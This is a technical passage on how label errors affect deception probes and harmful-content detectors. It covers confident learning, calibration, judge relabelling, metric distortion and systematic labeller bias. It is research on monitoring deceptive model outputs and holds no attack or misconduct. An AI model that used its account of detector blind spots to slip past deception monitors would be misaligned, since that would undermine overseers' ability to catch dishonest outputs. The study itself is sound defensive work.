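Most safety benchmarks contain similar numbers of safe and unsafe examples, but unsafe examples are rare in logs of ordinary use, so even a tiny error rate can make many of the positive labels wrong. Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and gets a random 1% of the labels wrong. The researcher correctly labels 99 of the deceptive responses but also labels 99 of the 9,900 honest ones "deceptive". Half of the 198 responses labelled "deceptive" are therefore honest, although 99% of all the labels are correct.

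If π is the share of true positives and η is the flip rate, the share of labelled positives that are wrong is

(1 − π)·η / [(1 − π)·η + π·(1 − η)].

Exactly half of the labelled positives are wrong when the flip rate η equals π, the fraction of responses that are deceptive. If only 0.1% of responses are deceptive and the flip rate is 1%, 91% of the labelled positives are wrong.

The same imbalance makes the errors easy to find. Only one of the 9,802 responses labelled "honest" has the wrong label, so the researcher would find 99 of the 100 errors by rereading the 198 labelled "deceptive", which are 2% of the data. The remaining error would do little harm. By the calculation in the section on high-dimensional probes, the effective sample shrinks by only about 2% even when 1% of the negatives are hidden positives.

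This works when annotators make mistakes in both directions. If they only overlook positives, every positive label is correct and all the errors are among the negative labels, where a random check would rarely find one.

### Scores from models that have not seen the example

When neither class is rare, a model can help to choose which labels to reread. The researcher trains a classifier on the labelled data and looks for examples with a recorded label to which it assigns a low probability. The classifier must not have trained on the examples it scores, because a probe with 4,000 features and the default C = 1 gives every training label a probability of 99.8%, whether the label is right or wrong.

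Cross-validation solves this problem. The researcher splits the hundred responses into ten groups, trains a probe on nine, uses it to score the tenth, and repeats until every response has a score from a probe that was not trained on it.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a popular way of using these scores and released it as the open-source package cleanlab. For each class, their method takes the examples with that label and sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the held-out models give to the class. Suppose the average is 0.6 for "deceptive" and 0.8 for "honest". The method counts a response labelled "honest" as truly deceptive if its probability of being deceptive is at least 0.6, and a response labelled "deceptive" as truly honest if its probability of being honest is at least 0.8. If a response passes both thresholds, the method picks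 the more probable class, and if it passes neither, the method leaves it out of the count.

These class-specific thresholds matter when the classifier is more confident about one class than the other, as it usually is when one class is rare. A single threshold of 0.5 would then count too many members of the rare class as mislabelled.

The method also uses the counts to estimate the error rate. Suppose it counts 36 of the fifty responses labelled "deceptive" as deceptive and 4 as honest, and leaves out the other 10. It scales the 36 and 4 up to total fifty, which gives 45 and 5, so it estimates that five labels are wrong. It does the same for the other class, removes the likely errors, and gives the remaining examples extra weight to make up for those it removed.

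Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, including that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. That condition fails if a labelling rule calls every sincere mistake about medieval history a lie. A probe trained on nine of ten groups of examples then learns the rule and agrees with the wrong labels in the tenth. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, did not match well with the images that people found doubtful.

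Other methods use the same kind of model but different evidence of wrong labels. Consensus trains several models on different subsets of the data and, for each example, counts how many of the models not trained on it predict its recorded label. The area under the margin (AUM) needs only one training run. At several points in the run, it takes the score for the recorded label minus the highest score for any other label, then averages these margins. A low or negative average suggests a wrong label.

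The high-dimensional example shows why AUM has to track margins over the whole training run. The first step of training from zero moves the probe in the mean-difference direction. After this step, a mislabelled response has a margin of about 3,270 and a correctly labelled one about 4,710, up to a common scale. Long training ends at the hard-margin solution, where both have the same margin. Even after the first step, the wrong labels have positive margins, so a rule that flags only negative margins would find nothing. The researcher has to rank the responses and reread those with the lowest margins.

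### How many flags are right?

Even a good score produces many false alarms. Suppose a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation with the mean-difference classifier on the same hundred responses, ten of them mislabelled at random, and flags every response whose held-out prediction contradicts its recorded label. Each classifier trains on ninety responses and is right about 85% of the time on the ten held out.

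The classifier contradicts about 8 of the 10 wrong labels and about 14 (15%) of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of these 22 flagged labels, or about 36%, are wrong. If the researcher deletes all 22 responses, 78 remain, one or two of them with wrong labels.

The table compares three ways of using the flags at different error rates. It gives the number of clean examples that would be equally useful, calculated as n(1 − 2η)² for random flips. The rechecking column assumes that the second reading is always right. The last column assumes that the researcher ignores the flags and labels the same number of new responses, with as many errors as before.

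| Wrong labels | Flagged | Really wrong | Do nothing | Delete the flagged | Recheck the flagged | Label as many new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 2 | 92 | 86 | 99 | 104 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 | 81 | 81 | 97 | 95 |
| 10% | 22 | 8 | 64 | 72 | 94 | 78 |

Deleting the flagged responses helps when 10% of the labels are wrong, makes no difference at 5% and does harm at 2%. Rechecking them is always better than deleting them, because it keeps the correct ones. At 10%, rereading 22 responses is also worth far more than labelling 22 new ones, and at 2% new labels are the better use of time. (The formula assumes that deletions are random, which they are not, since the classifier disagrees most with the responses that happen to look like the other class. A rough calculation that allows for this gives nearly the same results.)

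These figures are for a weak classifier trained on a hundred examples. With thousands of examples, the held-out predictions would be more accurate, and more of the flagged labels would actually be wrong. The method is least reliable on small training sets, where each example matters most.

### Rare examples that are correct

The formula wrongly treats all correct examples as interchangeable. The classifier that scores the one honest response in verse was trained on no other verse, so its prediction is very unreliable. A researcher who deletes every flagged response may delete that one too.

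A rare class has the same problem. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* illustrates it with a hundred artificial points, ninety in one class and ten in the other, with five labels flipped in each class. After the flips, ten points have the rare class's label, and five of those labels are right. The ten points that AUM rated least trustworthy included the whole rare class, so deleting them would have left no examples of that class to train on.

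Another test of AUM used real text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, which keyword rules had labelled as spam or not. The five messages that AUM ranked as most likely to be mislabelled were all labelled spam, and three of them really were spam.

This happens because a classifier trained on unbalanced data is usually too sure about the common class and not sure enough about the rare one. The proposed remedy is to calibrate the classifier before computing any trust scores. A calibrated classifier's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the examples to which it gives a 0.8 probability of belonging to a class do belong to that class. One way to calibrate a classifier is to fit an S-shaped curve that turns its raw scores into probabilities, using labelled examples that it did not train on.

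The researchers compared four methods of finding wrong labels, with and without calibration, on 19 datasets. The labels came from rules of thumb, such as calling a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and between 3% and 50% of them were wrong. For each method, they removed the least trusted examples, trained a linear classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on clean test data. Calibration significantly lowered the loss for all four methods. The uncalibrated methods also removed examples of rare classes faster than other examples, but the calibrated ones did not.

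Calibration began to help with a few dozen held-out examples, which is a lot to hold out from a set of a hundred, and improved little beyond a few hundred. The held-out examples also need clean labels. When their labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels, calibration made the results worse as often as it made them better. This comparison does not support the researchers' claim that calibration helps regardless of noise in the calibration labels. They also used clean labels to choose how many examples to remove, and a researcher with that many clean labels might do better to train on them.

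Deleting examples does the most harm when they are scarce positives. A training set with five positives and 1,750 negatives is equivalent to about 20 balanced examples, and removing one correct positive reduces that to 16. With so few positives, a researcher can read all five to check their labels.

### Relabelling with a judge model

Language models can now recheck datasets too large for people to reread. For *DT-Guard* (2026), a detector of harmful requests and responses, the developers combined 1.9 million examples from public datasets that had defined harm differently. They used a language model, GLM-5.1, to relabel every example under a single scheme as "safe", "unsafe" or "borderline", then compared the new safety labels with the old ones over several rounds of voting. Experts checked the cases where the votes for a new label were unanimous, and the developers kept the corrections that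 the experts confirmed.

Expert review matters because a judge model can make the labels worse. If the model is right 90% of the time and a researcher replaces every label with the model's, a dataset with 5% wrong labels ends up with 10%. If the model only flags labels for people to check, it cannot add errors. It would flag about 14 labels in every 100, of which between 4 and 5 would be wrong. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar process, with two phases of relabelling and human adjudication.

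The DT-Guard developers removed an example when the experts rejected its proposed correction, which looks like a mistake. In these cases the judge was consistent but wrong, so they are probably the most useful examples for a detector trained on the judge's other labels. It would have been better to keep them with the label the experts thought right.

*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another detector of harmful requests, reviews a subset of the detector's errors on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. This may well be right, given the other audits. But people who check only the cases where their own system disagrees with the labels will tend to find label errors whose correction improves the system's score. A fair check would also include a random sample of cases where the two agree.

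### More labels or better ones

A researcher with a fixed budget must also decide whether to buy many cheap labels or a few good ones. Under the formula for random flips, a label with error rate η is worth (1 − 2η)² of a clean one, so a label that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.16. If such labels cost a tenth as much as clean ones, the price of one clean label buys ten of them, equivalent to 1.6 clean labels. At that price, cheap labels are the better buy if they are right more than about 66% of the time, whatever the size of the budget.

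Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this choice and found that the size of the budget matters. They fine-tuned language models on yes-or-no questions about reading comprehension, science and everyday situations. The good labels came from the original datasets, and the weak ones from a much smaller language model. They priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, in an invented currency, and trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

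With a budget of $64 or less, spending everything on weak labels gave the best results. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of weak and good labels worked best. At $257, about 90% of the labels in the best mixture were weak, and accuracy was 77%. From about $1,000 upwards, spending all or nearly all of the money on good labels worked best, and accuracy reached 87% at $4,097.

So the formula holds only for small budgets. Mallen and Belrose explain that once the model has seen enough weak labels to learn what it can from them, each further one adds little. The formula predicts no such limit because it assumes that errors are random and average out. But a small model probably gets the same kinds of question wrong each time, so more labels from it repeat the same mistakes.

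Larger models needed fewer labels. In a test on exam questions with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate, 256 good labels were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but they were enough to draw out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. For fine-tuned detectors built on large models, a few careful labels may be a better use of money than many cheap ones, even on a small budget.

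These were fine-tuned models, which can draw on what they learned before fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for a linear probe with several thousand weights. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the questions about which the partly trained model was least certain. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. It also slowed the work, because labelling could not start until the first stage of training had finished.

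## How can a detector be judged when the test labels are wrong too?

Test labels usually come from the same annotators or rules as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of error. Besides making the detector worse during training, these errors make its test scores misleading, to a degree that depends on the measure used.

### What random errors do to each measure

Suppose a deception probe is right about 95% of responses, and a random tenth of the test labels are wrong. The probe agrees with a label when both are right (0.95 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.1), so its measured accuracy is 86%. With a flip rate of η,

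measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)·true accuracy.

A perfect detector would score only 90% on this test set. A researcher who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to estimate the true accuracy of a detector that scores 86%: (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95.

The AUC depends on two other rates. Let α be the share of wrong labels among the responses labelled "deceptive", and β the share among those labelled "honest". Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived the relation

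measured AUC = (1 − α − β)·true AUC + (α + β)/2.

To see why, we can pick one response at random from each labelled group. Both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the detector then ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to its true AUC. Both are wrong with probability αβ, and then its correct rankings count as mistakes. Otherwise the two responses belong to the same true class, and either is equally likely to score higher. With α = β = 0.1, a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.86.

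When positives are rare, α can be far larger than the flip rate. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, and random errors in 1% of the labels made half of the "deceptive" labels wrong. A detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would then have a measured AUC of about 0.73.

The false positive rate can be even more misleading. The responses labelled "honest" include a share β of deceptive ones, and the detector flags most of those because it works:

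measured false positive rate = (1 − β)·true false positive rate + β·recall.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses labelled "honest" are really deceptive. A detector that catches 90% of deceptive responses would flag 90 of them. If it also flags 10 of the 9,900 honest responses, its measured false positive rate is 1%, but its true rate is about 0.1%, because 90 of the 100 apparent false alarms are correct detections.

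The same label errors hardly matter at a high false positive rate, where a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 9.2%. They matter most for detectors that screen large volumes of ordinary traffic, because developers run those at very low false positive rates. They can also lead a developer to choose a bad threshold. The formula implies that recall cannot exceed the measured false positive rate divided by β. If 1% of the "honest" responses are deceptive and a developer sets the threshold to give a measured rate of 0.1%, any detector will catch at most 10% of deceptive responses.

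Menon and colleagues also give a formula for recovering the true rates from the measured ones, but at low rates a small error in β can change the result greatly. In the example above, with every "deceptive" label correct, the formula returns the correct value of 0.1% if the researcher uses the true β of 1%. With a β of 0.8% it returns 0.28%, and with 1.1% it returns 0.01%. Rereading the 100 flagged responses is more reliable than estimating β that precisely.

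### When rankings survive

Many decisions depend only on how the detectors rank, and random label errors often preserve that ranking. If every label has the same chance η < 1/2 of being wrong, the better detector still has the higher expected measured accuracy, but the expected gap between two detectors is multiplied by 1 − 2η. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that read both images and text, uses the same argument to show that random label swaps could not have produced a gap it had found. It adds that errors that depend on the detector's score could enlarge a gap.

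A smaller gap between two detectors takes more data to detect. When the detectors disagree on an example, a flipped label reverses which one is scored as correct, but it does not change how often they disagree. The test set therefore has to be 1/(1 − 2η)² times as large, where η is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times at 10% flips and 2.8 times at 20%.

If the rate of labelling errors differs between the classes, accuracy measured against those labels can rank detectors wrongly. Suppose half the responses are deceptive, and annotators overlook 40% of the deceptive ones but never mislabel an honest one. Detector A catches 90% of deceptive responses and flags 10% of honest ones. Detector B catches 70% and flags 2%.

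| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| Detector B | 84% | 76% | 74% |

B has the higher measured accuracy because it misses more of the responses that the annotators also missed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labelled classes, still ranks the two detectors correctly. Menon and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy follows the same formula as the AUC, and that no other weighting of the two error rates does so for every α and β. When annotators are more likely to miss one class, researchers should compare detectors by balanced accuracy or AUC.

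Label errors are harder to deal with when their probability depends on the example. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible ranking of examples still has the highest AUC on noisy labels. The conditions are roughly that annotators err more often on examples closer to the true boundary. This result does not guarantee that the better of two imperfect detectors will have the higher AUC on noisy labels. If the test labels share a systematic error with the training labels, a detector that has learned the error will score higher than one that has not, as the next section explains.

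### Choosing C on noisy validation data

Choosing C means training a probe at several values and comparing their scores on held-out labels, so the same rules apply. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that a perfect classifier, if one exists, also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, provided that errors depend only on the true class and the right label is always the most likely one. They also bound the error from using a limited number of labels. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% chance that a classifier's accuracy on unlimited noisy data is no more than 4.8 points below its validation score. With 100 labels, the bound is 15 points.

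*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) similarly recommends stopping training when accuracy on noisy held-out labels begins to fall, provided that those labels come from the same distribution as the training labels.

Large differences between values of C are easy to see despite the noise, as in the four-example dataset of Long and Servedio. The difference in the high-dimensional example was much smaller. Accuracy was 86% for a small C and 84% for the hard margin, and flipping 10% of the validation labels reduces the measured gap to 1.6 points. If the two probes disagree on 5% of responses, the gap reaches two standard errors with about 500 clean validation labels or 780 noisy ones. A researcher with a hundred responses cannot detect the difference, but the wrong choice lowers accuracy by only two points.

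Kantamneni and colleagues fixed their two probes in advance because they expected a choice based on corrupted validation scores to be arbitrary. They were right for a flip rate of one half, where every probe has a measured AUC of 0.5, but probably too cautious for lower rates. With 20% flips in balanced classes, the gaps in AUC between probes shrink to 60% of their true size, but the probes keep their order on average.

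The best validation score overstates accuracy even when it identifies the best C. Suppose ten probes, each trained with a different C, would all average 86% measured accuracy. If each were scored on its own hundred validation labels, the highest of the ten scores would average about 91% by chance. If the probes share a validation set, their scores are correlated, so the bias is smaller. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect on public leaderboards. On one test of airline customer-service agents, the leader's score fell by 3.07 points after correction, and five of the seven models were statistically tied for first place. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on labels that they did not use to choose C.

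### Real errors and real rankings

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied real annotation errors. They used confident learning, described in the previous section, to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and crowd workers confirmed about half of the flags. They then compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet before and after correcting the labels.

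The ranking on the whole test set barely changed. The study's well-known reversal occurred only on the originally mislabelled images, where the large model NASNet fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Originally mislabelled images would have had to make up about 9% of a whole test set, instead of 3%, for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on it.

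Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. The procedure may also have contributed, because it used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag suspicious ImageNet labels and counted an image as correctable only if workers agreed with the alternative label it proposed. That favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably ResNet-18, which has a similar design.

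Experts later examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and found a problem with the label in 16% of them. Most of these images fitted several labels or none. The finding raised the estimated error rate for the test set from 6% to about 20%.

Later work, in a field with many more label errors, found that correcting them did change rankings on a whole sample. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied tests of systems that turn English questions into database queries. They found errors in more than half the items they checked in one version of BIRD, a leading benchmark. They also drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set, corrected the errors in them, and rescored 16 systems. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places.

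A hundred items is a small sample, so some of the change in ranking could be chance. Before correction, the ranking on these 100 items matched the ranking on the full set well (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). It matched the ranking on the same items after correction poorly (0.32). Most of the change therefore came from the corrections. Some of them rewrote a faulty question as well as its answer, so the systems also had clearer questions.

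If two test sets rank systems in the same order, that is only weak evidence that either set is labelled correctly. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of BIRD's development set is wrong. It also found that systems with nearly equal scores on that set kept the same order on BIRD's hidden test set far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of annotation error, so systems that match those errors score higher on both.

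### When only the failures are re-examined

Developers of safety classifiers often respond to bad test labels by rereading the cases their detector got wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open detector of harmful prompts. Its developers reviewed 1,420 failures on English safety benchmarks against their own written policy. They judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the detector was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and they left 41 unresolved.

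The developers judged the label to be wrong for 77% of the harmful prompts that the detector had apparently missed, but for only 3% of its false alarms. The prompts labelled harmful in the benchmarks included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". The table gives the scores before and after the developers corrected the labels. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful.

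| | Missed harmful prompts | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, raw | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.909 |
| Smaller model, corrected | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| Larger model, raw | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.921 |
| Larger model, corrected | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.959 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the larger model's raw rates as 7.7% and 4.7%, so its row is uncertain.)

The developers call the corrected scores a conservative lower bound, because they did not review every failure and they counted the unresolved ones against the detector. But, as with GLiGuard, nobody reviewed the cases where the detector and the label agreed, so the review could only improve the scores.

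The examples suggest that the detector and the label sometimes made the same mistake. If annotators labelled harmless jokes as harmful, the detector probably flagged some of them too. At its raw rates, the smaller model would flag 905 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 43 of 1,000 labelled safe. If 5% of those 905 prompts are really harmless, the detector has about 45 more false alarms, which roughly doubles the total. A review of failures would miss these because the detector's output matches the label.

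Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns against it in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In the guidance's worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test of the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed. The new test detects 86.3% of patients with the condition, while the revised figures imply 97.8%.

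The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve apparent agreement if it decided the disputed cases. Coin tosses would have attributed about half of HaloGuard's failures to wrong labels, close to the share that the developers did. They would not have produced the split between 77% and 3%, so the review did find real errors in the labels, but it cannot provide a corrected score.

The choice of standard also favours the detector, because its developers generated its training data from the same policy they used to judge the labels. That is reasonable for a customer who wants that policy enforced, but comparisons with other detectors are unfair unless they are also scored on the corrected labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* avoids this problem by relabelling 32,460 items from nine safety datasets under one set of 15 categories, regardless of how any detector had classified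 them.

### A fair procedure

To judge the detector fairly, the researcher draws a random sample from the whole test set and has new annotators label it without seeing the old labels or the detector's answers, which could sway them. The researcher then scores the detector on the new labels and reports a confidence interval with each rate. The FDA's approach to unclear test results is a good model for cases the annotators cannot settle. The researcher calculates the scores twice, counting those cases once as positive and once as negative.

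Relabelling a random sample of 800 test prompts would take less work than the 1,420 reviews HaloGuard's developers carried out, and it could show whether their smaller model misses 3% of harmful prompts or 9.5%. If half the prompts in the test set are harmful, the sample contains about 400 harmful ones. A detector that misses 12 of those has a miss rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 5.2%, which excludes 9.5%. The sample would be too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 4.3% from one of 3.2%, since 13 false alarms among 400 safe prompts give an interval from 1.9% to 5.5%.

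A very low false positive rate has to be measured on a different sample. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 3,000 truly honest responses chosen at random. It takes less annotation to run the detector on many more responses and have annotators read everything it flags, mixed with unflagged responses so that they cannot tell which were flagged. In the example of 10,000 responses labelled "honest", they would read the 100 flagged ones and find 10 real false alarms, a rate of 0.1% with an interval from about 0.05% to 0.19%. If they also read 100 unflagged responses and found no deception, up to 3% of the other 9,800, or nearly 300, could still be deceptive, so recall has to be measured on a separate set of carefully checked positives.

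## Why does tolerating outliers fail when labels are systematically wrong?

A soft margin can tolerate a wrong label because the correct labels nearby outweigh it. In the one-dimensional example, ten correctly labelled honest responses kept the boundary in place over a wide range of C, despite the mislabelled one beside them. This works when errors are few, scattered and labelled differently from their neighbours. If a labelling rule gets one kind of response wrong every time, the errors lie together and share the same wrong label, and a boundary that fits them all can be almost as simple as the true one.

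### A labeller who mistakes evasiveness for deception

Suppose two numbers describe each response. The truth, t, is +1 if the response is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. The style, a, is +1 if the response sounds evasive and −1 if it sounds plain. The two are independent, and a hundred responses contain 25 of each combination. The labeller marks every deceptive response correctly but also marks honest responses as deceptive when they sound evasive.

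| Kind of response | t | a | Recorded label | t + a + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, evasive | +1 | +1 | deceptive | 3 |
| Deceptive, plain | +1 | −1 | deceptive | 1 |
| Honest, evasive | −1 | +1 | deceptive (wrong) | 1 |
| Honest, plain | −1 | −1 | honest | −1 |

Although a quarter of the labels are wrong, the line t + a + 1 = 0 puts every response on the side of its recorded label, at or beyond the edge of the margin, so every response has zero slack.

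Training finds this line. If the score is w₁·t + w₂·a + b, the hard margin requires w₁ − w₂ + b ≥ 1 for the deceptive, plain responses and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 for the honest, evasive ones. Adding these gives b ≥ 1. The honest, plain responses need w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1, so w₁ + w₂ must be at least 2. The shortest w that achieves this is w₁ = w₂ = 1, which gives evasiveness the same weight as deception.

Changing C does not help, because the recorded labels would be the same if t and a were swapped, so the two features get equal weight at any C. From C = 0.04 upwards, the detector learns the line above. Between 0.02 and 0.04 the weights are smaller but the decisions are the same, and below 0.02 the detector flags everything. The true rule (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, b = 0) would reduce ½|w|² by only half a unit, but it would need 2 units of slack for each honest, evasive response, or 50 in all.

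Moving the threshold does not help either. Plain deceptive responses and evasive honest ones have the same score, so any threshold flags both kinds or neither. If the detector flags both, it makes 25 false alarms, and if it flags neither, it misses 25 deceptions, so its true error is never below 25%. Its true AUC is 0.875.

More data would not help either. A million responses would contain the same four kinds with the same labels, so they would impose the same constraints on w and b and produce the same line.

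If the labeller instead gets a random 25% of the labels wrong, most labels for each of the four kinds are probably right. The chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is about 0.3% with 25 responses of a kind and below one in ten million with 100. Random flips at this rate have the same effect as having a quarter as many clean examples, so four times as many labels make up for them.

In a probe with thousands of features, the difference between the two kinds of error may not show at first. In the earlier model with 4,000 features, deception shifts the activations along a vector μ of length 3. The table gives the approximate true AUC of a mean-difference classifier if evasiveness shifts them along a perpendicular vector of the same length.

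| Labelled responses | Clean labels | 25% flipped at random | Evasive marked deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

With a hundred responses, random and systematic label errors do similar harm. With a thousand, the harm from random flips has almost disappeared, while the detector trained on systematic errors has already stopped improving.

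### Why the usual remedies miss these errors

A bounded loss does not help, because the wrong line fits every recorded label, while the true rule contradicts 25 of them. Even a plain count of errors, which the hinge loss approximates, is lower for the wrong line.

Correcting the loss for known error rates fails too. The labeller marks half of the honest responses as deceptive and none of the deceptive ones as honest, so η₋ = 0.5 and η₊ = 0. When the loss is a count of errors, the corrected total is −25 for the wrong line and 0 for the true rule, so training still selects the wrong line. The correction assumes that errors are random within each class, but here the mislabelled responses are exactly the evasive half of the honest ones.

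Northcutt and colleagues' confident learning relies on the same assumption. It flags nothing here, because a classifier trained on any nine-tenths of the data learns the same line. Ranking the responses by margin does little better. The 25 wrong labels have a margin of 1, but so do 50 correct ones, so a researcher who rereads all 75 responses finds one error for every two correct labels.

If the same labeller also labels the held-out test set, a researcher using that set to choose between the wrong line and a perfect lie detector would pick the wrong line. The wrong line has a measured accuracy of 100% and AUC of 1, while the perfect detector, which flags exactly the responses with t = +1, has a measured accuracy of 75% and AUC of 0.83.

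Something close to this has happened with RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The most accurate published model's predictions differ from only 1.2% of the test labels. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the errors, so checking every label that differs from its prediction would find at most 11% of them.

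Memorisation may explain part of this agreement, because 35.2% of test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. But if the errors are spread evenly, that overlap is too small to explain most of it. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria. Some of the "errors" are therefore probably disagreements about what counts as a letter, and a model can learn an unwritten definition as easily as a mistake.

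### The one-half rule

Whether more data can overcome label errors depends on the local error rate. Let p be the probability that a response with given features is truly deceptive, and let η be the local error rate for those features. Assume for now that η is the same for deceptive and honest responses. The recorded label is "deceptive" with probability

q = p·(1 − η) + (1 − p)·η,

which rearranges to

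q − ½ = (1 − 2η)·(p − ½).

The best classifier for the recorded labels flags a response when q is above one half, and the best classifier for the truth flags it when p is above one half. If the local error rate η is below one half, q and p are on the same side of one half, so the two classifiers agree. If η is above one half, they give opposite answers. The average error rate does not determine whether they agree. In the two-feature example, the average is 25%, but the local rate is 100% for honest, evasive responses and zero for the other three kinds.

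If the labeller is less consistent, the soft margin follows this rule exactly. Suppose C = 1 and the labeller marks only some of the 25 honest, evasive responses as deceptive. With 12 such errors, training gives w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, and the detector is always right. With 13, training gives the line t + a + 1 = 0, and the true error rises to 25%.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) proves a general version of this result. If errors depend only on the features and no input has more than a 40% chance of being mislabelled, a detector that is one percentage point worse than the best at predicting the recorded labels is at most five points worse than the best at predicting the true labels. Therefore, if a training method approaches the best possible prediction of the recorded labels as data accumulate, it also approaches the best prediction of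 the true labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* had already reached that conclusion for errors of this kind.

The rule supports ignoring the label errors when every local error rate is below one half. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, recommend simply minimising mistakes on the noisy labels, and prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the resulting error. They tested this by fitting a linear classifier to features from a network trained without labels, much as a probe is fitted to activations. The classifier achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs labelled by crowd workers.

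When the two classes have different error rates, rates below one half are not always low enough. Suppose 60% of responses with the same features are deceptive, and the labeller misses 30% of the deceptive ones but never mislabels an honest one. Only 18% of the labels for these responses are wrong. But only 42% of the labels are "deceptive", so the best classifier for the labels predicts "honest" and is wrong 60% of the time. The theorem therefore also limits the gap between the two error rates, and this limit is stricter where the features leave more doubt about the truth. Where the features settle the truth, the condition reduces to the one-half rule.

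No training method can correct for systematic errors from the labels alone, because correct labels could look the same. A careful labeller would produce the same data if 42% of such responses were deceptive. Likewise, a perfect labeller would produce exactly the hundred labels in the two-feature example if evasive responses were deceptive. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when label errors depend on both the features and the true class, some classification error remains in the worst case however much data a learner has, and that this error is proportional to the noise level. Reducing it takes some clean labels or strong assumptions about the label errors.

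Local label error rates are most likely to exceed one half when a fixed procedure produces the labels. A keyword rule gets the same case wrong every time, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes are scattered. Diochnos gives the example of pseudo-labels, which a previously trained classifier assigns to new data. If that classifier is biased on some kinds of input, it may mislabel more than half of them, and the next classifier then trains on those labels.

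### What the rule does not promise

The theorem compares two best possible classifiers, and a detector trained on a hundred responses may be far from both. Cannings and colleagues show that support vector machines approach the best classifier despite noisy labels, but their proof uses a Gaussian kernel, bounded inputs, and a penalty on w that weakens at a suitable rate as data accumulate. Under further conditions, noisy labels do not slow the rate at which the classifier's error shrinks. With enough data, a machine with a Gaussian kernel can follow a boundary of any shape, but no realistic number of labelled responses would be enough in 4,000 dimensions.

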